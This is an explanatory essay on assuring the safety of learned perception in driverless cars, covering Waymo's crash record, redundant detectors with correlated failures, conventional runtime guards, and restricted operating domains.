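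Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how conventional assurance can work despite the limits on testing. On the first day, the makers of a new aircraft system may need confidence for only the 100,000 hours that the first few aircraft will fly in the first year, rather than for a billion hours. With a high θ, a test of 10,000 hours is enough, and ten copies of the system can complete it in six weeks. The first year's flying then supports a prediction for the second year, when more aircraft are in service.

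Process evidence, such as reviews and traceability records, is the main source of a high θ. But Bensalem and colleagues expressed doubt about "possibly perfect" networks. A pedestrian detector that already misses people in tests has a θ of zero, however well its developers kept their records.

The developers can claim something weaker, for instance that they are 99% confident that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study claims of this form. In the worst case, a wrong claim means that the detector misses everyone, so the chance that it misses the next pedestrian is

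0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate. No real detector that has passed a test misses everyone, and the test results would rule out that extreme. But the calculation shows why a small doubt about the evidence can matter more than the number the evidence supports. A team that might have leaked test images into its training data has such a doubt.

### Waymo's record

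The best operating record for a system that depends on learned perception comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. They compared the taxis' crash rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles.

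Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed than human drivers did. They had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections in which anyone was hurt (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people. The researchers all worked for Waymo, but the crash reports came from a federal database that others can check.

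Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that a learned system can drive more safely than people in some cities before anyone can fully explain how training works. It supports LeCun's view that useful technology can come before its theory. It does not show that weak process control is harmless, because Waymo has its own safety reviews and tests new software in simulation. The cars also use several kinds of sensor, drive in a mapped area and can get remote advice from staff, so the record can't be credited to learned perception alone.

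The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At a rate of 10, human drivers would have about 0.6 fatal accidents in 56.7 million miles, with a 57% chance of none. By the rule of three, a fleet needs 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than that rate, and 3 billion to show that it is ten times better. The national rate is only a rough benchmark for city streets, but a better one would probably not change the scale of the mileage needed.

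A tenfold improvement in safety may still not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the existing toll, would be a disaster. Waymo also updates its software, so a good record over many versions suggests that the company knows how to release safe updates, but it cannot rule out a rare fault in the newest one.

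### When two channels are better than one

If nobody can show that one system is reliable enough, engineers can add a second that does the same job in a different way. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. As with the two hardware units described at the start, if the misses were independent, both systems would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters.

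This multiplication fails when some pedestrians are hard for both. Suppose one in 1,000 is a hard case, such as someone in dark clothes in heavy rain. Each system misses a tenth of the hard cases and none of the others, so each still misses one in 10,000 overall. Both miss the same person in

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one encounter in 100,000. The second system has made the car ten times safer instead of 10,000 times safer. In general,

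chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two systems find the same situations difficult. It can also be negative. If the camera misses people mainly in the dark and the radar mainly misses people who stand still, few pedestrians will defeat both, and the pair may do better than independence predicts.

Independence has proved hard to achieve in conventional programming. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later analyzed the data and found that a majority vote among three versions still reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. This is a worthwhile gain, though Daniels and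 Tudor point out that different versions cannot protect against an error in the requirements they share.

Nobody can establish independence by testing either. To show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together less than once in 100 million encounters, the team would need to test 300 million encounters. The second system was supposed to make a test of that size unnecessary. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to conventional software.

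Two learned detectors share additional faults if their developers used the same labelling instructions, the same pretrained network or images from the same streets. They may also face situations that are in no training set. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data would have included such a case, and note that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them. They consider diversity helpful but not strong assurance.

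### Trust in a conventional guard

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust in learned components as possible. They start from the requirement that engineers understand the critical parts of a system almost completely. Since nobody understands a large network that well, the network should not be a critical part. Conventional engineers should build a guard that watches the system, checks each action against a safety property and takes over if necessary. The guard combines a runtime monitor with a fallback, which is a simple way to bring the system to a safe state.

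Their example is an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a specified block of airspace. A neural network can fly the aircraft, even if nobody fully understands how. A conventional navigation system checks the position, and a conventional guidance system turns the aircraft back if it approaches the boundary. Neither system has to recognise anything in an image, so ordinary process control and safety standards cover both.

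A guard like this allows engineers to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the controller fails × chance that the guard has a fault

Suppose the network heads out of the airspace on one flight in 10,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the guard has no dangerous fault. Even if a faulty guard failed every time it was needed, the aircraft would leave its airspace on at most one flight in a million, apart from hardware breakdowns. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the guard has a fault does not vary with the weather or the aircraft's position. The engineers still have to judge the network and the guard separately. If both use a map with the boundary in the wrong place, the 99% confidence in the guard is misplaced.

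Nuclear power stations use several layers of control and protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target. The limitation system still matters because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

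The guard needs a safe state to fall back on. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and a ventilator that stops can kill the patient.

### When the guard has to see

A car is a harder case. A conventional guard can apply the stopping-distance rule, but if it relies on the driving network for pedestrians' positions, it has the weakness described earlier and misses everyone the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard cannot provide assurance for the car, however carefully engineers have verified its code.

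The guard could instead use radar and conventional signal processing to brake for any obstacle. Volvo's emergency braking might have played this part in Tempe if Uber had not switched it off. Such a guard can be well assured, but it reacts late. In the earlier example, a car doing 14 metres per second needed 21 metres to stop. If the guard first reacts when a woman steps into the road 15 metres ahead, the car travels 7 metres during the half-second delay and has 8 metres left for braking. It hits her at

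√(14² − 2 × 7 × 8) ≈ 9.2 metres per second

or about 33 km/h. A network that had recognised her on the kerb could have slowed the car beforehand.

False alarms are another limit. A guard that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can make the guard less sensitive, but then it will miss more real obstacles. Braking also does not prevent every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

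A third option is to give the guard its own learned perception. It may then recognise the woman on the kerb, but engineers can no longer claim that it probably has no faults, so the calculation for the geofence no longer applies. The chance that both systems fail depends again on how often the same pedestrians are hard for both to detect. The car also needs a rule for which system to follow when they disagree. Always following the one that reports a pedestrian is safer, but the car then responds to false alarms from both.

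Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more ambitious form of learned perception, in which the car predicts its next sensor readings and treats a mismatch as a warning. For example, if a vehicle it has been tracking suddenly vanishes, the car can infer that something undetected is blocking its view. This would catch some errors that an ordinary detector misses, but the system's mistakes can also make its wrong predictions look correct. If it cannot detect white lorries against clouds, it will predict a road without a lorry, and its sensor readings will appear to match that prediction until the car crashes.

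In their preferred design, learned systems drive and handle most hazards early, and a conventional guard handles the rest. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and is about to run over it. The guard, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard. A separate learned safety system could avoid the emergency stop by changing lanes first. The learned safety system does not have to be highly reliable for this purpose, because the guard still brakes if that system fails.

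This is a sensible division of work, but the strong assurance covers only the hazards that the conventional guard can detect and prevent. The safety of the woman who steps out 15 metres ahead still depends on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards for perception as a hard problem and accept that in practice engineers will also need some trust in learned components.

### A narrower operating domain

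Engineers can also make the task easier by restricting the conditions in which the car drives. Limiting it to dry roads in daylight reduces the number of test encounters needed from 120,000, which covered day, night, dry weather and rain separately, to 30,000. The car then has to detect when it is about to leave those conditions, and it needs a safe way to stop if rain begins during a journey. A rain sensor may be enough to detect the rain, but recognising roadworks or an unusually crowded pavement probably requires learned perception again.

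Bloomfield and Rushby extend the idea with "micro-ODDs", small sets of conditions, each with a conventional guard suited to it. In slow traffic, the guard might use short-range radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use conventional image processing to monitor the road further ahead and reduce speed earlier. This should reduce false alarms and make interventions gentler, but another component must choose which guard to use, and engineers must assure that component too. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the architecture plausible but do not report testing it on a road vehicle.

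They also suggest changing the system itself. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus could run on a dedicated track instead of sharing its route with cars and pedestrians. It would then not need sophisticated learned perception, and conventional equipment could guard it, but it could carry passengers only along the track.
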